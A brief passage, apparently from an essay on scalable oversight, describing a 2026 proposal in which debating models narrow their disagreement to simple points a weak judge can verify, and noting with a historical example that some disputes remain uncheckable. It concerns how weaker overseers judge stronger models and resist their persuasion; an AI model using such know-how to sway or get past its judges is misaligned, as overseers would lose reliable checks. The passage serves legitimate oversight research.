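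*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check. The judge would then have less persuasion to resist. Pro and Con could do this for the dates and the telegrams, but they would still disagree about whether the chancellor could have overruled his generals, which the judge couldn't check.
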